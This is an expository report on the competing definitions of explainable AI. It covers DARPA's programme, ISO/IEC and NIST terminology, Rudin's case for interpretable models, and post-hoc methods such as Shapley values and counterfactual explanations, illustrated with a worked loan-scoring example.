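# What Explainable AI Means: Competing Definitions and Their Shared Core

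## Where the term came from and how its key words are used

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Most of its work concerns machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a model until it fits a set of examples. The finished model may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers, standards bodies and courts all ask for explainable systems, but they define "explainable" differently, and what a developer has to build depends on the definition.

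People who ask for explainable AI can want incompatible things. If a bank uses a large neural network to decide on loans, an auditor may want the bank to replace the network with a scoring rule short enough to read. The bank's head of lending may want to keep the network, because it predicts defaults well, and attach a reason to every refusal. Official guidance does not necessarily settle which meaning is intended. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs its system from design to deployment, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision. It lists six main types of explanation, including the responsibility explanation, which covers who is involved in developing and managing the system. A bank could provide that explanation in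 full without anybody understanding the model.

### From printed rules to DARPA's programme

Even in early systems that used no machine learning, an accurate record of a program's steps was not always an explanation people could use. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, worked with hand-coded if-then rules and could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Other expert systems (programs built from the rules of human specialists) did much the same. These lists accurately showed the rules the programs had followed. But Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account of the US defence research agency's work on the subject, write that these early systems fell short of what users needed for comprehension, and that a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself a sufficient explanation.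 GUIDON, a teaching program based on MYCIN, needed extra tutorial rules before it could convey the strategy behind a diagnosis to a student.

The phrase "explainable AI" is usually credited to Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso, who used it in 2004 for a feature of a US Army training game that let trainees ask computer-controlled soldiers why they had acted as they did. The first system described by the phrase therefore dealt with agents acting over time, a case that much of the later literature neglected in favour of single predictions.

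Gunning and Aha attribute AI's more recent success to methods that build their own internal representations, such as random forests, deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns to act by trial, error and reward). These models perform well, but people learn very little by inspecting them. DARPA announced a programme on this problem in 2016 and started it in May 2017, planning to run it for four years. Gunning and Aha report that DARPA defines explainable AI as systems that can "explain their rationale to a human user", show what they do well and badly, and give people an understanding of what to expect from them later. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand systems through effective explanations, and because the programme's researchers were drawing on the psychology of human explanation.

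DARPA had in mind users who depend on a system's output. Gunning and Aha mention an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a system recommended certain activity for further investigation, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand how it makes decisions to use it well on later missions. Eleven teams worked on models and interfaces for such users, and another worked on the psychology.

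DARPA pursued three technical strategies at once. "Deep explanation" altered neural networks so that they learned features easier to explain, or trained a second network to generate explanations. "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured or causal models from the start, such as lists of rules. "Model induction" experimented with a model's inputs and outputs to infer an approximate, explainable version, leaving the original unchanged. DARPA pursued several strategies because it saw a tension between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning and Aha illustrate with a graph they call notional. They write that explanations had to be judged by whether they helped people, although an automatic score would have been convenient. This required experiments on users' satisfaction, their mental picture of the system, their performance at a task and the appropriateness of their trust.

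### A refused loan, and the vocabulary it needs

An invented lender, much simpler than the bank, makes the basic terms concrete. It scores each applicant with a formula:

score = 1.0 × income − 1.5 × debt + 0.5 × years in job

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars, and the lender approves anybody who scores 1.0 or more. One applicant earns $30,000, owes $20,000 and has held the same job for a year, so the inputs are 3, 2 and 1. The score is 3.0 − 3.0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the lender refuses. The average applicant earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has held the same job for three years, and scores 4.0 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.0.

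Anyone who asks this lender for an explanation has to say what they want explained. This is the *explanation target* (philosophers call it the explanandum), and it might be this one refusal, the whole formula, or the lender's reasons for weighing debt so heavily. The most common division is between local and global explanations. In the technical specification TS 6254, the international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025) call an explanation *local* if it describes how a model arrived at a single prediction and *global* if it describes how the model's predictions come about in general. For this lender, "Your debt took 3.0 points off your score" is a local explanation, while "Every $10,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 1.5 points" and the formula itself are global.

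The *recipient* is the person or group the explainer has in mind; other authors write explainee, addressee or audience. What works as an explanation depends on what the recipient already knows. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, take this idea from Halpern and colleagues and illustrate it with a man who has lung problems and lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address still needs to hear that burning waste releases particles that reach deep into the lungs, while someone who knows how dangerous incinerators are needs only the address. In the loan example, the loan officer knows the formula but needs the applicant's figures, whereas the applicant already has those figures and needs the formula.

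The lender's formula is an *interpretable model*, simple enough for a person to follow directly. An *opaque model* is one that people cannot follow by inspecting it. Many writers say "black box", but ISO/IEC list two different conditions under that name. A closed box is one from which only the outputs can be obtained. An opaque box lacks "intrinsic interpretability", meaning that its structure does not hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. If the lender keeps its formula secret, the applicant faces a closed box, and disclosing the formula would let the applicant follow it. Disclosure does not remove opacity, so a neural network is still opaque after its owner publishes every weight.

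Even a readable formula would not fully meet DARPA's definition. It gives the rationale for the refusal, and anybody can use it to work out the decision for the next applicant. But to know its strengths and weaknesses, a user would also need to know whether people who score above 1.0 go on to repay and for which groups the score goes wrong, and the formula doesn't show either.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account that somebody produces for an existing model instead of reading it directly from the model. ISO/IEC note that people often use such explanations for opaque models, but also for others. An outsider with access to the lender's scores but not its formula could raise the debt figure one unit at a time, see the score drop by 1.5 each time, and report that debt counts against applicants.

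*Faithfulness* is the degree to which such an explanation matches how the model actually produced its output. Suppose the refusal letter gives the applicant's postcode as the reason. The applicant may well believe this, which gives the explanation *plausibility*, but it is unfaithful because the formula doesn't use postcodes. Anyone can catch this error because the formula has only three terms, but if the model were opaque, nobody could catch it just by looking.

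The final draft of TS 6254 contains a distinction close to this one. ISO/IEC (2025) define a rationale as the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system's decisions are based. A justification is information sufficient to choose a given decision, whether or not it played any part in the system's process. "You owe two thirds of a year's income, and that is too much" would be a justification, because it gives sufficient grounds for refusing even though the formula computes no such ratio. In the draft, an explanation may express either, so an account can satisfy the definition and still be unfaithful. ISO/IEC use the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to agree with the system's actual decisions. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a stand-in can match every decision while using a different process.

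### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

The literature has no settled way of dividing the work between these two words. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a proposal for describing all explanation methods in one framework, found no consensus and sorted the existing positions into three. Some authors treat the words as synonyms, particularly in surveys and applied work. Others hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default. Still others reverse this: an explainable model is interpretable by default, but an interpretable model may fail to yield a valid explanation. (Zhong describes the view that interpretable models explain themselves as making interpretability a "prerequisite" for explainability. The argument as reported is that interpretability is *enough* for it, which is a different claim, and the slip is a fair sample of how slippery the pair is.)

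More than two of the key terms are used as synonyms. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) collected published definitions of explainability, interpretability, transparency and understandability in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*. For each term, they found at least one source that defined it as how understandable the system is to humans. They also criticise a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for using "interpretability" in two ways, first for how far a model makes sense to a person and later for the ability to explain something to a person.

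Authors who distinguish between the terms do so in different ways. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, name transparency, interpretability and explainability as three core elements of machine learning in the natural sciences. As Krajna and colleagues describe the scheme, transparency concerns the learning method and its principles, interpretability concerns the model together with the data, and explainability also involves a person, who needs an account suited to their expertise. In the loan example, transparency means that the lender can state how it arrived at the three weights. Interpretability means that somebody can then see, from the weights and the applicant's figures, that debt lowered the score by 3.0 points. The refusal becomes explainable only when the lender puts this in terms the applicant can understand.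 Roscher and colleagues add that explainability requires domain knowledge, and in this example it takes somebody who knows lending to connect the weight of 1.5 with default. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a quite different distinction, between models that are readable by design and post-hoc accounts of all other models.

The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), does not settle the usage of all three terms, since it has headings for explainability and transparency but none for interpretability. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, reproduces the standard's definition of explainability as a "property of an AI system to express important factors influencing" its results "in a way that humans can understand". The standard treats transparency as a separate property, which means that relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about the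 system.

Three years later, in TS 6254, ISO/IEC conceded that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". They adopted "explainability" as the umbrella term so that the specification would be useful to people facing regulations "labelled one way or another". Under their new definition, an explainable system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A system that prints the important factors in plain language meets the 2022 definition, but to meet the 2025 one, it must also enable a particular audience to grasp the reasons. A note adds that explainability methods may enable people to interpret the system for themselves, as well as producing explanations for them. The lender's formula could therefore be explainable to its loan officers but not to its customers.

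The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept both words. Its AI risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". NIST links transparency to what happened, explainability to how the system made its decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the refused applicant, transparency would mean learning that a score of 0.5 fell short of 1.0, explainability would mean seeing the formula with the figures filled in, and interpretability would mean learning that the lender treats heavy debt on a modest income as a warning that the loan will not be repaid.

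NIST thus ties interpretability to the user, while other authors tie it to the system's inner workings. Krajna and colleagues define explainability as a technical understanding of the connection between a model's inputs and outputs, and interpretability as the ability to explain what is happening "behind the curtain". An engineer who traces a neural network's mechanism is therefore working on explainability by NIST's definitions and on interpretability by theirs. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems uses the terms much as Krajna and colleagues do, with interpretability referring to how the underlying technology works and explainability to how the system came up with a given result.

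Some evidence suggests that people who do this work lean the same way. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language models, ten in industry and five at universities. Ten of the 15 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. Ten of the 15 also tied explainability to the model's outputs and decisions. This is roughly the reverse of NIST's division. Yet seven of the 15 agreed that the terms are interchangeable. Since seven and ten add up to 17, at least two of those seven must also have given interpretability its own meaning when pressed for one. Practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics did.

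Dhaini and colleagues interviewed only 15 of the 94 experts they approached, all of whom work on language, and they warn against generalising from the percentages. The study cannot establish what most of the field means, but it gives reason to worry that a developer who reads "interpretability" in NIST's framework might document the inside of the model, when NIST was asking what the output means to a user.

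Writers also disagree about which term describes the user and which describes the system. Verhagen and colleagues treat interpretability as passive and subjective, depending on what the user knows about the system, and explainability as active, with the system clarifying the information it discloses. Zhong similarly distinguishes an observer's reading of something from giving an account to somebody else. But Verhagen and colleagues point out that Rosenfeld and Richardson use the terms the other way round, with explainability meaning the user's ability to understand an algorithm's logic and interpretability meaning the provision of representations of that logic. To verify that a product was explainable, a buyer would have to test its users under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, and the product's own output under Verhagen and colleagues'.

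From here on, this report uses "explainability" as the umbrella term, as ISO/IEC's 2025 specification does, to cover both readable models and explanations added afterwards. An "interpretable model", like the loan formula, is one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its reasoning directly. Where an author uses either term differently, the report gives that author's meaning. These definitions leave open whether the auditor is right that only a readable model deserves to be called explainable.

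## The view that an explainable system is a model people can follow

On this view, a system is explainable only if people can follow the model itself, so attaching reasons to an opaque model's outputs does not make it explainable. An auditor who holds this view might want a bank to replace its neural network with a short scoring rule, because people could then read the rule to see how the bank decides, without having to trust a separate explanation. The view's weakness is that "follow" has several senses, and people may be able to follow a model in one sense but not in another.

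### Three tests for a transparent model

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three kinds of transparency.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person given the inputs and parameters can work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The loan formula passes this test, since anyone can calculate the score of 0.5 from 3, 2 and 1 by hand. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned the test into a survey with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output, and used the share of correct answers as the measure.

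The test for *decomposability* is whether each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that can be stated in plain words. The loan formula passes this test too. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails, however short it is. Lipton also warns against reading too much into weights. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the modeller also included old age, infancy and weak immunity.

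*Algorithmic transparency* means that someone can prove, before seeing the data, that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton holds that this is possible for linear models but not for modern deep learning. It might matter a good deal to a lender that refits its formula every month, but probably not to a refused applicant.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treat the three as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too neat, because a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. If the lender relabelled its inputs A, B and C, anybody could still compute the score, but nobody outside the lender could say what the 1.5 was for. Anyone who calls a model interpretable therefore has to say which test it passes, as Lipton recommends.

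### Rudin's argument

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) made the best-known case for insisting on such models. She calls a model "interpretable" if its makers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. They might, for example, force predicted risk to rise with debt. She thinks the details vary too much between domains for a single definition. She uses "explainable" for an opaque model that somebody has later built a second model to mimic. The loan formula is therefore interpretable in her sense but not "explainable".

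Her first premise is that explanations "must be wrong." Suppose the bank builds a simple model to explain its network. If the simple model matched the network exactly, the bank could use it and discard the network. Otherwise, it misdescribes the network in some cases. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and an applicant reading one explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

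Even a stand-in that gives the same outputs as the original model may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that used only age and criminal history.

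The premise holds for what Rudin calls an explanation, which is a replacement for the whole model, but not for everything called an explanation. "The network ignores postcodes" replaces nothing and may be entirely true. Rudin objects to partial statements for a different reason, that they leave out too much. She shows two heat maps of the areas an image classifier focused on in one photograph of a dog. One map is the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Saying that an explanation leaves out too much is a weaker criticism than saying it is wrong, and critics have to prove it for each method separately.

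The second premise is that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. Rudin limits this claim mainly to data whose columns are already meaningful, such as income or number of arrests. She dismisses DARPA's graph of accuracy against explainability, which Gunning and Aha call notional, because it has no units and no data behind it. Her evidence includes a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, in which entrants were told to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each part, much as the loan formula does, and won one of the prizes. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable and opaque models on that data.

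She also gives a general reason to expect such results. Finite data usually allow many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy, and she calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. Rudin suspects this happens often, but she concedes that finding the readable model may be computationally hard.

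She therefore concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She suggests a legal rule against using a black box for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule that would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Three rules against COMPAS

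Rudin's main exhibit is a list of rules for predicting whether somebody will reoffend within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer found it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe the algorithm, CORELS, which searches for the rule list that minimises

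share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ sets the penalty for length. In this comparison λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to cut the training error by at least half a percentage point. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions scores better.

Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They split the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between parts. The ten rounds gave slightly different lists, so the 66.5% describes the method's accuracy more than that of the exact rules above. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of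 COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms that record only age, sex and prior offences.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against complexity than it first appears. Rudin herself says that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. In ISO/IEC's terms it is a closed box but perhaps not an opaque one, so matching its accuracy mostly shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire did not make it more accurate. The better evidence is that Angelino and colleagues' lists also matched the accuracy of random forests, which are hard to read.

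A readable model can still be inaccurate or unfair. Both systems are wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones. But a critic can see where the rule list's disparity may come from, because the rules use age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data tend to be younger and have longer records. Angelino and colleagues say they do not advocate using these particular lists.

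### What the refused applicant receives

On this view, the explanation of the loan refusal is the formula with the applicant's figures in it. The applicant can check the arithmetic and see every way of making up the missing half point. About $3,300 less debt would be enough, as would $5,000 more income or another year in the job. Rudin objects to letters that offer an applicant just one such change (a *counterfactual explanation*), because the lender doesn't know which change the applicant would find easiest.

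The formula also shows what the lender left out. A loan officer who learns that the applicant has large savings can see that the score doesn't include them, and can weigh them separately. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and that many judges may not know this.

The applicant does not learn why the model deducts 1.5 points for debt rather than 1.0. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how the model works, not how the world works, so an explanation in this sense does not tell the applicant why indebted people default.

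### When the model is too big to read

A decision tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which is easy to understand. But if a lender used a balanced tree of 4,095 nodes, nobody could keep its 2,047 questions in mind, even though its form is as transparent as that of the three-rule list. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

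Any single applicant answers only 11 questions in the same tree. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. Rudin uses this difference to answer the objection. She imagines a lender that refuses anybody who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The full list would fill pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition they met, which is a complete and faithful reason for the refusal.

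This works for the applicant but not for the auditor, who needs an explanation of the whole model. It also works only for refusals, which Rudin assumes, because an approved applicant was approved for meeting none of the several hundred conditions. People who hold this view therefore need to limit the model's size as well as require a transparent form. Rudin's optimisation methods limit size by penalising every extra term, and she cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. The right limit still depends on the reader, so explainability is not quite a property of the model alone.

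### Whether people use visible models better

People may be able to follow a model without being able to do anything useful with that ability. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. Some saw a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others a model with eight. Within each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw only its prediction. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions agreed, so that only the presentation could cause differences in participants' behaviour.

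In the first experiment, as expected, people who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, which is Lipton's simulatability. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though everybody would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same results.

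Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped that step, and the disadvantage returned, except among participants who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. A later analysis of the first two experiments also suggested distraction, since people who saw all eight weights did worst at both predicting the model's output and pricing the apartments.

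It is less clear how much the number of inputs matters. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested how well people could pick out the more accurate model. The simplest kind of explanation helped most, but the number of inputs had no detectable effect.

A defender of interpretable models has good replies. All the apartment models were simple regressions, and the "black box" was the same kind of model with its weights hidden. The experiments therefore tested whether to display the weights, not whether to replace a complex model with a simple one. A bank could adopt the formula and keep the weights off the screen until someone asked for them. The researchers also found their trick apartment by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom raised the predicted price. An auditor does the same kind of reading, with more time and a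 different purpose than a layperson earning $2.50 for the task.

These replies defend the model but give up part of the theory. If the same visible weights help an auditor but distract a buyer, nobody can tell from the model alone whether showing them is useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues draw this conclusion and argue that users' behaviour should define what counts as interpretable.

### Large language models

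Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Language models with billions of parameters are a harder case. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin and Wortman Vaughan co-wrote, still defines interpretable models by explicit decision logic and now adds "human-scale complexity" to the definition. It calls such models "preferred when feasible", but says that large language models "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools. This is consistent with Rudin's proposed rule, which applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists. But it means that people who hold this view have no model to recommend for much of what AI is now used to do.

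Some developers are trying to build large language models that people can follow. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed these attempts in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and found that researchers had tested most of them only at small or moderate scale.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model as the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that they labelled training text with over 33,000 concepts and placed a concept layer just before the model's output. Each candidate word's score is therefore an exact sum of contributions, many of them from named concepts, and an operator can change the output by turning a concept up or down. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models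 trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

But the concept module holds only 4% of the parameters. Most of the rest is a transformer, the standard network design for language models, and nobody can follow step by step how it computes which concepts are present. Steerling-8B is decomposable at its last step but nowhere near simulatable. Whether it refutes Moshkovitz and colleagues depends on which of Lipton's tests one applies, but it does not refute them by their own standard of human-scale complexity.

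Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to simulatability, on a far smaller scale, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then cut each model down to the parts it needed for a simple task. Choosing the right quotation mark to close a string took only 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the researchers could describe what each did. Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model made those mistakes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction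 have readable roles, unlike the weights of ordinary dense models.

Interpreting each circuit by hand took the OpenAI researchers about a day's work. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models will probably never match the most capable systems.

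## The view that an explanation is an account added to an opaque model

On this view, a system is explainable if somebody can produce a usable account of what it did, even if nobody can follow the model itself. This definition suits a head of lending who wants to keep the bank's neural network because it predicts defaults well, and who therefore cannot accept the auditor's idea of explainability.

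Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the usual argument for this view. The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. But the most accurate models for large datasets are often complex, and even experts struggle to interpret them. A complex model therefore cannot serve as its own explanation and needs a simpler "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. Rudin uses "explanation" in almost exactly this sense, and she objects to such explanations.

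The argument for adding explanations is persuasive in large part because modern networks are so big. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single image. Rudin replies that a readable model would often predict just as well. Her reply applies much better to a bank's tables of figures than to a large language model, so the case for adding explanations is weaker for a bank than for a company that runs a chatbot.

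### Explanation as a list of contributing inputs

Montavon, Samek and Müller's *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts from an already trained model and seeks a "functional" understanding of it, characterising its behaviour without trying to work out its internal workings. The paper defines an *interpretation* as a mapping of an abstract concept, such as the class "boat", into "a domain that the human can make sense of". Pictures and texts are such domains, but a list of undocumented inputs is not. An *explanation* is "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to a decision in a given example.

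Montavon and colleagues distinguish interpreting a class from explaining a single answer. A researcher can interpret the class "boat" by searching for the picture that makes the network respond most strongly for that class, which gives a prototype of what the network treats as a boat. An explanation concerns one particular photograph, and might be a heatmap that colours each pixel by its relevance to the answer "boat".

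They also separate two questions that a heatmap can be used to answer. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make an image more or less of a car. It scores each input by squaring its slope, where the slope is how steeply the output changes when that input changes slightly. Decomposition shows what makes the image a car, by dividing the output among the inputs. In the loan formula from earlier, the slopes are 1.0 for income, −1.5 for debt and 0.5 for years in the job, so sensitivity analysis gives these inputs the same scores of 1, 2.25 and 0.25 for every applicant, approved or refused. For the refused applicant, decomposition gives them 3.0, −3.0 and 0.5, which add up to the applicant's actual score of 0.5.

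### The refused loan, explained from outside

Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret but lets a consultant run it on any figures. The consultant starts with the average applicant, who scores 4.0, and swaps in the refused applicant's figures one at a time, noting how the score changes.

| Input | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $30,000 | −1.0 |
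| Debt | $10,000 | $20,000 | −1.5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Score | 4.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 in total |

This is a *feature attribution*, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The three numbers account for the whole gap of −3.5 points. For a linear formula with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the general rule:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

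The contributions depend on the comparison, though. They are 3.0, −3.0 and 0.5, as in the earlier decomposition, when the applicant is compared with an imaginary one who has no income, debt or job history. Both lists are correct, even though income is the strongest point in the applicant's favour in this one and counted as a weakness in the comparison with the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they want researchers to report the reference point along with the result.

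Neither list directly explains the refusal, because the lender approves anybody who scores 1.0. An applicant could be 3.0 points below average and still get the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Here, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed about $3,333 less, because the score was half a point short and each $10,000 of debt lowers it by 1.5 points. The consultant can find this figure without seeing the formula, by trying lower and lower debts until the decision changes.

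Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements for automated decisions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They wanted to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. The debt statement works well for altering a future decision but is less useful for contesting the current one. If the lender had recorded an applicant's income wrongly, a statement about debt would not reveal the error, while the attribution would at least show that income counted.

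### Shapley values

The consultant's method works neatly because the formula is linear, so $10,000 of debt lowers the score by 1.5 points whatever the applicant earns. Neural networks are rarely linear. Suppose the lender also deducts one point from applicants who earn less than $35,000 and owe more than $15,000. The refused applicant now scores −0.5, which is 4.5 points below the average applicant, and the effects attributed to income and debt depend on the order of the swaps. If the consultant swaps in income first, income lowers the score by 1.0 point and debt then lowers it by 2.5, because the debt triggers the penalty. If the consultant swaps in debt first, debt lowers the score by 1.5 points and income lowers it by 2.0.

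Shapley values settle this by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here they give −1.5 to income, −2.0 to debt and −1.0 to years in the job, which add up to −4.5. The penalty belongs to income and debt jointly, so they split it equally. In general, the value for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

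where *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are "present", and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. For income, the sum has four terms:

- With nothing swapped in yet, income costs 1.0, with weight 1/3.
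- After years in the job alone, it costs 1.0, with weight 1/6.
- After debt alone, it costs 2.0, with weight 1/6.
- After both, it costs 2.0, with weight 1/3.

The weighted total is −1.5.

Lundberg and Lee used these values in a general method called SHAP. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per input, and proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the base value and the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

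The values are unique only once somebody has decided what "missing" means, since most models cannot run with an input left out. The consultant above filled the gap with the average applicant's figure. A second option is to average the model's output over the figures of all applicants, and a third is to average it only over applicants who share the inputs already known. Sarpong and Commey note that the last two options give the same values only when the inputs are independent of one another. If postcodes predict income, the third option can attribute part of a refusal to a postcode even though the formula never uses postcodes, while the second attributes none of it to the postcode. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the third option, but several of their shortcuts for computing it assume independence.

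They need shortcuts because *n* inputs form 2ⁿ sets, which is 8 for the loan but more than a billion for a model with 30 inputs. One shortcut builds on LIME, a method that varies an input slightly, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with a particular weighting of the samples, this kind of fit gives the Shapley values.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think that "which explanation is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, because each explanation follows from its own assumptions. That is a fair account of the mathematics, but if one method ranks debt first and another ranks income first, somebody still has to choose which ranking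 goes in the letter, and the bank has an interest in the choice.

### How much an account may leave out

Rudin complains that explanations "must be wrong", treating any mismatch with the model as a failure. Gilpin and colleagues treat mismatch as a matter of degree. They judge an explanation by its *interpretability* and its *completeness*. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for its user and uses vocabulary the user finds meaningful, and it is complete to the extent that it accurately describes the system's operation. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A printout of every parameter and operation in a network is perfectly complete but useless to a loan applicant, who would easily understand "you owe too much" but could predict very little from it.

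Because it is difficult for a description to be both simple and complete, Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method by the whole curve from its simplest descriptions to its most complete ones, instead of at a single point. For the original loan formula, the simplest description is nearly complete. Anyone who has the three contributions and the average figures can work out the weights, then use them with the base score to predict every other applicant's score. The same list for the bank's network would be little help in predicting the next applicant's score, because the network may weigh debt differently at a different income.

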